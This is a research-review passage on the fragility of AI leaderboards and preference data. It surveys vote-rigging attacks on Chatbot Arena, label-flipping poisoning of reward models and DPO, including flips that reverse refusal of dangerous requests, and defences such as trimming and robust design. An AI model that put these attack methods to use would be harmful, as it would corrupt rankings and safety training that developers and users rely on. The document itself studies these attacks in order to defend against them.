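The number of votes that must be removed to change a result is roughly the score gap divided by the typical product of a vote's surprise and leverage. Halving the gap therefore has the same effect as doubling the leverage, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the fragility to either. But the evidence shows that the headline result, in which removing two votes was enough, depends on an extremely small gap.

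Huang, Shen and colleagues also removed votes at random. Removing 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials, and removing 0.1% left it unchanged in 97%. Random removal of 1% typically moves an estimate by a tenth of its standard error, so the first result implies that the gap between the top two models was only about 0.07 standard errors, and the second implies about 0.06. Even if the true gap were that size, a new sample of equally many votes would reverse their order about 47% of the time. In the other eight datasets, removing 1% at random never changed the leader.

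Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how much the near-tie between the top two models mattered by deleting every vote involving the second-place model. Changing the leader then took 38 removals instead of two. When they deleted every vote involving the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. So two removals were enough in the full dataset mainly because the top two models were nearly tied.

Several dozen votes is still only about 0.1% of the dataset. So few can matter because the 57,477 votes are spread over 64 models, so an average model takes part in about 1,800 of them, or 3%. Most of the other votes provide little information about which of two given models is better.

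A statistically clear lead can still depend on a few votes. Broderick and colleagues split this sensitivity into the signal (here the score gap), the noise (the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of data points) and a factor for the shape of the distribution of influence scores. Their limit on the shape factor implies that removing K points can move an estimate by up to about √K standard errors, within the approximation. For 38 votes, this is about six standard errors, far more than a test of statistical significance requires. If the auditor may remove a fixed fraction of the data, K grows with the dataset, so collecting more data does not reduce the maximum change, even though it shrinks the standard error.

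Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a stricter kind of reversal, in which the lower model's entire 95% confidence interval must end up above the higher model's. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, flipping one vote reversed the order of the scores, and flipping 12 separated the intervals. Across their datasets, the stricter reversal required on average 13 times as many changes. Their intervals use an approximation that ignores some sources of uncertainty, but the result suggests that a few votes can create an apparently clear difference as well as break a tie.

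They also deleted all the votes on one model at a time, which leaves every vote between the other models intact. On Chatbot Arena, deleting the most influential model, which had 6.2% of the votes, moved 28 of the others by up to ten places, even though the only comparisons lost between those models were indirect ones through the deleted model. The best predictor of the size of the disruption was how well connected the deleted model was. Close scores no doubt made it easier for models to change places, but the changes came from which models had been compared with each other.

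### Why MT-bench is harder to change

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Other results in the table count against the explanation based on expert annotators. When a language model was the judge, changing the leader on MT-bench still took 1.67% of the votes, far more than on any of the crowdsourced sites. Changing the leader in the tennis data, which has neither questions nor annotators, took 2.16%.

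The percentages also exaggerate the difference between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-bench needed 46 times as many removals, but its percentage is almost 800 times as high, only because Chatbot Arena has 17 times as many votes, most of them on other models. MT-bench covers only six models, so each takes part in about a third of the votes. An average model there has about 1,120 votes, compared with 1,800 on Chatbot Arena, so a single vote should move its score slightly more. The 40 and 92 removals for MT-bench are close to the 38 and 63 for Chatbot Arena without the leader's nearest rivals.

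Parts of the MT-bench ranking are also fragile. Oyarhoseini and colleagues swapped second and third place by removing 13 votes or flipping seven. The questions and annotators were the same as for first place, so first place was probably stable mainly because GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude-v1. Designed questions may have helped widen that lead by exposing differences that casual prompts miss. Testing this would require votes on the same models with both kinds of prompt.

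### Adding votes to a live leaderboard

An auditor who can remove or flip votes has more power than most attackers. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, point out that an outsider usually cannot change a platform's stored votes and can only add new ones. Additions are often weaker than removals or flips. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed nine added votes to change the leader on Chatbot Arena, compared with three flips. On MT-bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, they found no set of additions up to 5% of the dataset that changed the leader.

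An attacker on Chatbot Arena faces two further obstacles, because the site chooses which models to compare and hides their names until after the vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that the hidden names are only a small obstacle. For most models, simple classifiers based on word counts could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model.

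They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Raising a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, while raising the last-place model, ranked 129th, by four places took 381. The higher-ranked model already had 47,703 votes and the lower-ranked one only 2,443, which fits the theory that scores based on fewer comparisons move more easily. The attacks took far more prompts than votes, about 206,000 for the first and 24,000 for the second, because the attacker had to wait for the target to appear.

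Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided most of this wait by using every pair the site offered. The attacker identifies both models and casts whichever vote most improves the target's position relative to the model just above it. With 20,000 new votes, this raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target. In one test the target never appeared in the new votes but still rose five or six places. Some of those votes lowered its rivals' scores directly, and others changed scores through shared opponents. They report that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a ranking.

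Oyarhoseini and colleagues later used influence scores to choose votes, which cut the average number of actions needed to move a model into or out of a top group from about 92 to 74. An attacker can therefore use the same scores that an auditor uses to find weak points.

### Defences against added votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Chatbot Arena's developers about the problem in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and checks for malicious users. In January 2025, the developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests, and said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Without defences, the attack would have cost about $440, mostly for training the classifier.

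These measures make an attack harder but do not rule it out. A statistical test can catch users whose votes differ from normal patterns, but an attacker can pass it by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model is not in the comparison. Publishing slightly wrong scores exposes attackers who copy them, but it also makes the leaderboard less accurate.

Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote in which a model lost despite a predicted chance of winning above 70%. Their attacks still raised the target model by six or seven places. The filter removes the surprising votes that were most influential in the audits, which limits how far any one vote can move a score. But it also discards honest upsets, which are part of the evidence that a favourite may be overrated.

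Outsiders cannot check the published data for coordinated voting. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena records do not identify voters and that one person may have cast many votes. Only the platform can therefore run an audit that removes one voter at a time to measure how much influence a single account has.

### Auditing the training data

The same method works for a reward model with frozen features. The vector z is then the difference between two test responses, such as a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request, and the auditor counts how many training comparisons determine which scores higher. For the leaderboards, Huang, Shen and colleagues needed less than three minutes on a laptop to check the top place and the top five in about 50,000 votes. A reward model with thousands of features needs more computation, and if training updates the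 whole network, every exact check requires another training run.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* tests influence estimates on reward models as a way to detect biased labelling and to guide non-expert annotators towards experts' judgements. A developer can use such estimates to choose which labels to inspect, but finding biased labels doesn't measure how few labels decide a behaviour, because a preference can rest on three comparisons that are all correct.

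Counting repetition takes less work than an audit, but what to count depends on the dataset. On a leaderboard, every vote on the same two models has the same difference vector apart from its sign, so the relevant count is votes per pair. The 64 models on Chatbot Arena form 2,016 possible pairs, with an average of about 29 votes each, while the 15 pairs in MT-bench average 224. Arena's count of repeated prompts does not measure this. For reward training, the more useful counts are Movva and colleagues' figures on how often responses differ in a given feature. Where a count is low, a few labels might decide the preference, and an audit can then test how many it takes.

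None of these studies audits the preference data behind a deployed assistant. The leaderboard results cannot replace such an audit, because a ranking changes whenever two scores cross, however close they were. A reward model's preference between two responses can also flip when their scores are close, but the flip may do little harm if the responses are almost equally good. An audit of training data would be most informative for comparisons where the developer expects a wide gap, such as between refusing a dangerous request and helping with it.

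## Trials of choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer can compute the difference vectors of candidate comparisons before anyone labels them, so they can choose a dataset in which each label has limited influence. Optimal design is the theory behind this kind of selection, and it covers how to choose measurements that make the fitted model as precise as possible. Several teams have applied it to reward models, mostly to reduce the number of labels needed rather than to limit the effect of wrong ones.

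### Precision and the effect of a flip

Fisher information measures how much a dataset reveals about the weights. For a linear reward model, it is the curvature matrix H from the section on linear models with β = 1, so each comparison contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The inverse of H approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights, so the variance of a predicted log-odds z·θ is about zᵀH⁻¹z. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that a comparison adds most when its responses differ widely and its outcome is uncertain. A chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player because the outcome is nearly certain, which makes p(1 − p) close to zero.

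A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which is the product of the curvatures along its principal directions. The earlier dataset, with 90 comparisons on feature A and 10 on feature B, has curvatures of 14.4 and 1.6, whose product is 23. With 50 comparisons on each feature, both curvatures are 8 and the product is 64.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a D-optimal design also minimises the worst prediction variance. If the variance of each comparison's predicted log-odds, xᵀH⁻¹x, is multiplied by p(1 − p), the products over the whole dataset sum to d, the number of features, so the largest of the N products is at least d/N. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by one plus its product. If some candidate had a product above d/N, the developer could raise the determinant by moving labels to it from comparisons with smaller products. So when the determinant is at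 its maximum, no candidate's product exceeds d/N, apart from rounding to whole comparisons.

This limits the first-order effect of any single label. Flipping the label on x changes the predicted log-odds of a comparison z by about zᵀH⁻¹x, which cannot exceed the larger of the two variances, xᵀH⁻¹x and zᵀH⁻¹z. When preferences are nearly even, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and both variances are at most 4d/N. With 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, one flip shifts a predicted log-odds by at most 0.04, and ten flips by at most about 0.4. This approximation is close to the exact value. If each feature has 100 comparisons, ten flips can turn a 60–40 split into an even one, which shifts the log-odds by 0.41.

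The limit is looser for one-sided preferences. Flipping a label can shift the log-odds of its own comparison by up to 0.11 if the model gives the label a probability of 90%, and by up to 1.0 at 99%. The limit also depends on the number of comparisons per feature. With 3,072 features and even preferences, it is 0.08 per flip for a dataset as large as HH-RLHF and 2.5 for one with 5,000 comparisons. No other design has a lower worst case. The limit covers only comparisons similar to the candidates, so it may not apply to a policy that learns to write very different responses.

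### Where precision and breakdown conflict

A D-optimal design can use very few distinct directions. The table shows three sets of 1,000 comparisons, all with 10 features, difference vectors of length one and nearly even preferences. The ceiling is the hyperplane bound from the earlier section, which applies to real-valued outcomes rather than single labels.

| Design | Largest shift from one flip | Ceiling on corrupted outcomes |
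|---|---|---|
| 955 on one direction, 5 on each of nine others | 0.80 | 3 |
| 100 on each of ten perpendicular directions | 0.04 | 50 |
| 1,000 different directions, evenly spread | 0.04 | 496 |

The two balanced designs are equally precise, but one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other. Mizera and Müller show that a design with only as many distinct vectors as features cannot have a ceiling above (N + d)/2d, which is 50 here. If the candidates include every direction at equal length, a developer can avoid this limit without losing precision by spreading the comparisons over more directions.

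Precision and robustness conflict when only a few candidates are the most informative. Müller (1997), in *High Breakdown Point and High Efficiency*, shows that in planned experiments the design with the highest breakdown point can differ from the most precise one. Suppose an experimenter fits a straight line to 1,000 measurements taken at settings between −1 and 1. The D-optimal design puts 500 measurements at each end, which limits the breakdown point to at most 250 corrupted outcomes. Spacing the settings evenly raises this limit to 500 but triples the variance of the slope. Even spacing would not make an L1 fit more robust, because that fit breaks down when about a quarter of the outcomes are corrupted under either design.

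Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, notes that designs concentrated on a few points also produce large biases when the assumed model is wrong, while more uniform designs have less bias but higher variance. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) examines a compromise that replaces exact repeats with clusters of nearby points. For a preference dataset, this would mean collecting near-duplicates of a comparison instead of relabelling it. A very tight cluster would raise the formal ceiling without adding useful protection, as in the earlier example where vectors moved by only 0.001.

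Some standard designs provide both precision and robustness. *Outliers and robust response surface designs*, a thesis on industrial experiments, finds that when effects are linear, factorial designs, which vary all factors at once, are the most robust to outliers, missing data and errors in the settings. In a preference dataset, the two responses in each comparison would differ by one unit on all ten features, in balanced combinations. With 1,000 comparisons and even preferences, the curvature for each weight is 250, compared with 25 when each comparison tests one feature. A flip then moves every weight by 0.004, rather than one weight by 0.04. But annotators who always decide by their strongest preference reveal little about the other features under this design.

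Precision and robustness also go together in many designs that compare a fixed set of items two at a time. Bailey, Schiffl and Hilgers (2012), in *A note on robustness of D-optimal block designs for two-colour microarray experiments*, study gene-expression experiments in which each slide compares two treatments. Dust or scratches can spoil a slide, so they ask how many slides an experiment must lose before some treatments can no longer be compared. If treatments are nodes and slides are edges, this is the smallest number of edges whose removal splits the graph. With *a* slides and *t* treatments, it is at most 2*a*/*t*, because at least one treatment appears on no more than 2*a*/*t* slides, and losing those slides cuts it off from the rest.

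A D-optimal design for such comparisons has the most possible spanning trees, which are minimal sets of edges that connect every item. Bailey and colleagues prove that several classes of D-optimal designs also tolerate the most losses, and they conjecture that all D-optimal designs do. But designs that tolerate the most losses are not always D-optimal. For eight treatments and 12 slides, only one of the four designs that tolerate the most losses is D-optimal.

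Their results concern missing observations, but they also bear on corrupted ones, because the ceiling in the hyperplane bound is half the number of comparisons that must be lost to split the graph. The earlier barbell of 20 items splits if it loses the 100 comparisons on its link, so its ceiling is 50. If its 9,100 comparisons were spread evenly over all pairs, splitting the graph would take about 910 losses, and the ceiling would rise to about 455.

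A D-optimal design therefore suits a developer who expects a few wrong labels in a large dataset, because it limits how far each wrong label can move a prediction. Müller (1998), in *Optimum robust testing in linear models*, reaches a similar conclusion for statistical tests, where D-optimal designs give both the highest robustness and the highest efficiency. A developer who fears that someone will corrupt a large share of the labels on one direction needs comparisons in many different directions and a fitting method that can use them.

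### Selecting comparisons for reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton tested D-optimal selection on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They froze three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained a small network on their embeddings. Existing reward models provided the labels in place of human annotators. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, sampled 20,000 possible comparisons, and used a selection rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 of them for labelling.

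Searching every subset for the largest determinant would take too long, so the team used an approximation. They calculated how much the determinant of the whole pool would fall if each candidate lost a little weight, and chose the candidates with the largest effect. In a pool with 9,990 comparisons on formatting and 10 on refusal, this rule would select all ten refusal comparisons first. It would also favour unusual comparisons that an attacker had added to the pool, since no other comparisons test the same direction.

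The team compared eight selection rules over five runs each. One alternative, entropy sampling, picks the comparisons whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. Another picks those with the largest predicted score gap. With the D-optimal rules, the model ranked new responses more accurately for the same number of labels, and results varied less between runs. Smaller batches worked better because the model could update its predictions more often. The paper shows the reduction in labels needed as learning curves and gives no overall percentage.

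All the rules also improved when they could pair responses to different prompts. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), attributes this to larger average score gaps between responses to different prompts, which lead annotators to make fewer errors. However, an annotator can compare a good recipe with a mediocre legal answer only if one scale of quality applies to both.

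*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) also uses optimal design, but with respondents who may lie strategically. It chooses D-optimal comparisons to learn what electricity customers would accept in return for shifting their consumption. With d features, the design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct comparisons, or 55 for ten features, and the planner can repeat them. Payments keep customers from lying, which the design alone would not do, by making the possible gain from a lie shrink as the number of questions grows. They would not deter an attacker who cares more about the trained model than about the payment.

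### Choosing annotators as well

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) selects an annotator along with each comparison. Its model gives each annotator a consistency parameter for each topic, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper proves that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. At a score gap of 2, an annotator with parameter 3 picks the better response 99.8% of the time, so the answer reveals little about the size of the gap. An annotator with parameter 1 picks it 88% of the time and provides nearly five times as much information.

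They tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using 3,072 features from a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and a budget of 5,000 labels. They grouped the annotators into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics. For each question, the trained reward model chose among two to four responses that people had already scored. The table gives the average human score of the chosen responses.

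| What the rule selects | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only, by Fisher information | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, ignoring p(1 − p) | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Comparisons only, by an uncertainty rule | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Neither (random choice) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Selecting both did best, but it beat random choice by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Selecting comparisons by Fisher information alone did slightly worse than random choice. In a simulation with five features, the same rule clearly beat random choice, with an average error in the weights of 1.48, compared with 3.30 for random choice. The simulated rewards followed the assumed model exactly, while real preferences may not. Also, 5,000 labels amount to fewer than two per feature, so any rule has little information to distribute among them.

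Liu and colleagues also tested their policy with incorrect consistency parameters. They drew true values between 0 and 2, added random errors of up to 3, and found that performance remained stable. This test covers misjudged annotators rather than flipped labels. The model requires every parameter to be zero or positive, so it can represent a careless annotator who answers at random but not a hostile one who prefers the worse response. Choosing annotators also gives up the protection of random assignment, because a hostile annotator who behaved well at first might be assigned more of the influential comparisons.

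Neither this trial nor the one by Shen, Sun and Ton flipped any labels. Both measure how efficiently a selection rule uses labels from the assumed source, so its resistance to flipped labels has to be inferred from the theory. For networks that keep learning new features, that theory relies on local approximations, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

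### Close calls or clear cases

Later trials disagree about which comparisons are worth labelling. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted score gaps worked better and that developers should spend more of the budget in early rounds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and its datasets matched or beat those from fixed selection rules with as little as one sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) filtered comparisons for online DPO first by the policy's uncertainty and then by reward margin, and found random selection hard to beat at equal budgets.

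Errors on close calls may explain part of the disagreement. The Bradley–Terry model already expects annotators to split on even comparisons, but annotators may also make mistakes that the model leaves out, and they probably make more of them on close calls. Suppose they accidentally reverse 5% of their labels on comparisons with an 80% preference. If they reverse more than about 16% on even comparisons, the clearer comparisons provide more information per label. At 30%, the clearer comparisons provide almost three times as much. A selection rule based on p(1 − p) alone would still choose the even ones.

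The trial that favoured small gaps could not detect this problem because it used a synthetic annotator and, as the paper acknowledges, ignored differences in how hard pairs are to label. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies control tasks, also used error-free labels in its main experiments. Its appendix reports difficulty with crowdsourced labels and suggests that annotators had different preferences.

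*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is more informative on this point because it used the recorded labels in Anthropic's data, including their errors. Across 50 runs with batches of 50 comparisons, a D-optimal rule did well early and then stalled. The rule did not use the labels, so it could not adapt. A method that favored both coverage and uncertain outcomes did best throughout. Real label noise therefore did not cancel the benefit of uncertain comparisons on this dataset, but the experiment did not vary the noise or test deliberately chosen errors.

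### Fewer labels to check each other

Collecting fewer labels removes some of the redundancy that dilutes wrong ones. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) aims for a less redundant set of labelled pairs when budgets are small. With a sixth of the labels, the lowest possible limit on the effect of a flipped label becomes six times as high, rising from 0.08 to 0.46 for HH-RLHF with 3,072 features.

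Better balance can more than make up for this in rare directions. In the earlier dataset, with 9,990 comparisons on formatting and 10 on refusal, four flips reverse the preference for refusing. If a developer instead buys a sixth as many labels and divides them equally, each feature gets about 833 comparisons. An attacker then needs about 250 flips to reverse the preference for refusing, provided 80% of the labels still favour it. The formatting preference becomes easier to reverse, also taking about 250 flips, down from 2,998. This selection is only possible if the pool contains hundreds of comparisons on refusal.

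How a rule treats earlier labels also affects which comparisons it selects. Shen, Sun and Ton tested two D-optimal rules. One counts the information from earlier rounds and selects comparisons that add what is missing. The other scores each batch on its own, so it selects comparisons in the same directions every round. Both outperformed the alternatives, which suggests that some repetition need not reduce accuracy much.

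Entropy sampling is more vulnerable to early errors. If an attacker reverses the first few labels on refusal, the model may predict with high confidence that people prefer compliance. Entropy sampling then stops selecting comparisons on refusal because their outcomes seem predictable, even though they would reveal the mistake. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons would ensure that some correct labels are still collected.

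### A second label or a new comparison

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a second independent label on the same comparison adds the same Fisher information as a label on a new comparison with the same difference vector. The direction of that vector matters far more than whether the comparison is new. In the dataset with ten refusal comparisons, one more label on a refusal comparison, new or old, raises the determinant of the information matrix by 10%, while one more label on a formatting comparison raises it by 0.01%.

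The two options differ when annotators make accidental errors and the correct answer varies from prompt to prompt. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) cite evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles twice give the same answer about 75–85% of the time. If errors are independent, 80% consistency implies that about 11% of answers are wrong.

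Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels to estimate how often the correct answer favours some feature, and the true share is 80%. Labelling 1,000 comparisons once each gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, while labelling 500 comparisons twice each gives 2.2 points, so it is better to label new comparisons. But with these numbers, it is better to buy a second label if creating a comparison costs more than about 1.9 times as much as labelling it, as it might when experts write the prompts.

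Second labels also help to find errors. Of the 500 comparisons, about 100 would receive contradictory labels. Among the 400 with matching labels, about 1.6% would be wrong, compared with 11% of single labels. These figures assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but two annotators who both favour long answers will often agree on the wrong response.

Neither Shen, Sun and Ton nor Liu and colleagues compared collecting repeated labels with collecting new comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) analyses the related choice of how many candidate responses, N, annotators should pick the best from to form a comparison. It recommends more candidates when human labels are scarce, and fewer candidates but more comparisons when labels are cheap. The paper says that finding the best candidate takes about log₂N pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of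 rounds in a knockout tournament. The whole tournament takes N − 1 comparisons (seven for eight candidates, rather than three), which weakens the case for a large N.

When an attacker chooses which labels to flip, second labels mainly make the attack easier to notice. Suppose the developer replaces the ten refusal comparisons with five that each have two labels, and four of the five favour refusing. Reversing the preference still takes four flips. If the attacker flips one label on each of those four comparisons, four of the five now have contradictory labels. If honest annotators disagree on 20% of comparisons, at least that many contradictions would occur by chance only 0.7% of the time. If they disagree on 37%, as the researchers and annotators behind HH-RLHF did, the chance rises to about 7%.

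The attacker can avoid contradictions by reversing both labels on two comparisons, so the second label has to come from a different annotator chosen at random. Someone who controls 5% of the annotators would then control both labels on only about 0.25% of comparisons. A developer can also repeat only the labels on the comparisons that most influence their own predictions, which are those with the largest variance xᵀH⁻¹x. In the original dataset of 10,000, these are the ten comparisons on refusal. Relabelling them takes ten more labels and, if the second labels split the same way as the first, raises the number of flips needed from four to seven.

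## Trials of removing, reweighting and adding comparisons after collection

A developer can change the geometry of a labelled dataset after collection by deleting comparisons, giving some less weight, or adding new ones. They can also keep the data and change the loss. Several of these methods work well against random noise but make deliberately chosen label flips more damaging.

### Removing the longest difference vectors

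In a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the gradient by β times the difference vector, so flips on the longest vectors can do the most damage. Yang and colleagues built two defences on this. Trim-K ranks all comparisons by the length of their difference vectors, deletes the K longest, whether or not their labels were flipped, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. K is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. A flip reverses a vector without changing its length, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot alter the ranking.

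Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but multiplies the loss of the comparison at rank r by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The comparison with the longest vector therefore has a weight of 0.09, the one at rank 24,000 has a weight of 0.30, and every comparison beyond rank 48,000 keeps its full weight.

Their guarantee for Trim-K covers every possible set of K flips. Let s be the length of the gradient shift that a flip on a given comparison causes, and let δ be the largest s that remains after trimming. The average gradient then differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean labels by at most

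(Kδ + sum of the K largest s) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

The first term bounds the error from deleting honest data, and the second bounds the effect of flips among the remaining comparisons. Dividing their sum by the curvature of the trimmed loss gives an upper bound on how far the parameters can move.

This bound does not show that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest s divided by N, and the bound for Trim-K already includes that amount. Suppose s is 2 for 1% of the comparisons and 0.2 for the rest. If K is 1% of the data, the limit is 0.020 without a defence and 0.024 with trimming. Trimming does better when the deleted comparisons support the same weights as the rest, because deleting them hardly moves the fit. The remaining shift then comes mainly from the surviving flips, which can contribute at most 0.002 in this example.

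In the earlier example, adding a correct comparison with a difference of five units to ten one-unit comparisons reduced the number of flips an attacker needed from four to two. Trim-K with K = 1 would delete the five-unit comparison and bring the number back to four.

### Results with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, using 384 features from a frozen text encoder. They chose 48,000 labels to flip in three ways: at random, by longest difference vector, and by their greedy attack, which aims to produce a particular policy. They measured the KL divergence of each trained policy from the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, using 100 candidate responses per prompt. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree.

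They also tested four existing methods. One corrects the loss for an assumed rate of random flips. DR-DPO gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits badly. WDPO and KLDPO aim to protect against differences between the people who supplied the labels and the people who will use the model. In the table, the penalty applies to the squared distance from the starting parameters.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Longest vectors | Targeted attack |
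|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-rate correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
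| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall from 0.155 to 0.018, is against an attack that flips exactly the comparisons Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 is due to losing 30% of the data, and trimming a clean dataset with the same K also gives 0.018. An attacker who knows about the defence would choose other comparisons.

The targeted attack is a harder test, and trimming alone left the policy further from the clean one than no defence did. Only 42% of the attack's flips fell among the 48,000 longest vectors, so trimming deleted about 20,200 flipped labels and 27,800 unflipped ones, and the share of flipped labels fell only from 30% to 25%. Trimming helped only when combined with the penalty, lowering the divergence from 0.1296 to 0.1176. The penalty provided most of the protection, but the choice of target favoured it.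 The attacker aimed for the mirror image of the clean policy, with the starting model halfway between the two, so pulling the policy back towards the starting model also pulled it away from the target.

WDPO and KLDPO did slightly better against this attack than either trimming method. But their divergence was about 0.1 in every column, even without flips, so they gained stability but learned less from clean labels.

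Ranking comparisons by vector length is useful only if attackers prefer to flip those with long vectors. Yang and colleagues compared penalised Trim-K, which deletes the comparisons with the longest vectors, with a version that deleted the same number at random from those with nonzero vectors. Trim-K's divergence was 0.009 lower than the random version's against the targeted attack. It was 0.004 higher with random flips, since comparisons with the longest vectors were no more likely than others to be wrong. Trim-K therefore defends against some chosen flips but has little effect on random noise.

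### The cost when few labels are wrong

Yang and colleagues describe the 30% setting as a severe stress test. They repeated the targeted attack with smaller budgets on three datasets, using 6,000 training comparisons from each. This time they measured divergence over only two responses per prompt, so these figures can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
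|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, penalised Trim-K at least doubled the divergence on all three datasets. With 10% flipped, it roughly matched ordinary DPO on Stanford Human Preferences and was still worse on the other two. These figures may overstate the harm, because the measure counts every departure from the unpenalised clean policy as an error, even when the answers are no worse.

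Setting K to the wrong value had less effect. With a true flip rate of 20% on Stanford Human Preferences, raising K from zero to 32% of the data lowered penalised Trim-K's divergence only from 0.039 to 0.036. Without the penalty, the same change raised the divergence from 0.074 to 0.089.

The pattern also held for a small neural network on frozen features. With 30% of the labels flipped, Trim-K raised the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297 without the penalty and lowered it from 0.141 to 0.115 with it. Recomputing the flip vectors every 500 training steps further reduced the divergence with the penalty to 0.106.

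### When trimming removes coverage

Long vectors also supply much of the curvature, because a comparison's contribution grows with the square of its vector's length. In the dataset with 9,990 comparisons on formatting and ten on refusal, if the responses in the refusal comparisons differ by two units instead of one, Trim-K with K = 10 deletes all ten. This prevents flips from changing the weight on refusal, but it also prevents honest labels from changing it, so the model treats refusal as it did before training.

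A smaller K can make a preference easier to reverse. With K = 6, four refusal comparisons remain, and perhaps three of them favour refusing. In that case, reversing the preference takes two flips instead of four. Anyone with the features can compute the ranking, so an attacker can tell which comparisons will be kept.

A developer who knows which preference to protect can delete comparisons by direction instead of length. Shi and colleagues, whose targeted flips damaged safety accuracy, also used their safety features to clean data. In their method, a comparison scores higher when its chosen response shows safe features more strongly, and unsafe features less strongly, than its rejected one. They report that deleting the lowest-scoring comparisons improves the reward model's safety accuracy. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the comparison's score, so the high-scoring comparisons that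 their attack flips would then score lowest and be deleted. The method should therefore work against both random and targeted flips on safety, provided the attack has not also corrupted the choice of features. But it would also delete honest labels that penalise needless refusals.

### Correcting for an assumed noise rate

A developer who believes that labels flip at random at a known rate ε can correct the loss instead of the data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary loss ℓ(t) at score gap t with

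[(1 − ε) ℓ(t) − ε ℓ(−t)] / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on the clean label when averaged over random flips at rate ε. In tests on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dialogue data, it was more robust to label noise than ordinary DPO. It was also by far the best method against random flips in Yang and colleagues' comparison, where it was given the true flip rate and reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010.

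The same correction nearly quadrupled the divergence under the targeted attack, from 0.289 to 1.079. By the flip identity, ℓ(−t) = ℓ(t) + t, a flip changes the corrected loss by t/(1 − 2ε) instead of t. At ε = 0.3, each flip therefore shifts the gradient 2.5 times as far, while the curvature at any given θ stays the same. The correction amplifies all labels to restore the signal that random flips weaken, so it also amplifies the flips chosen by an attacker.

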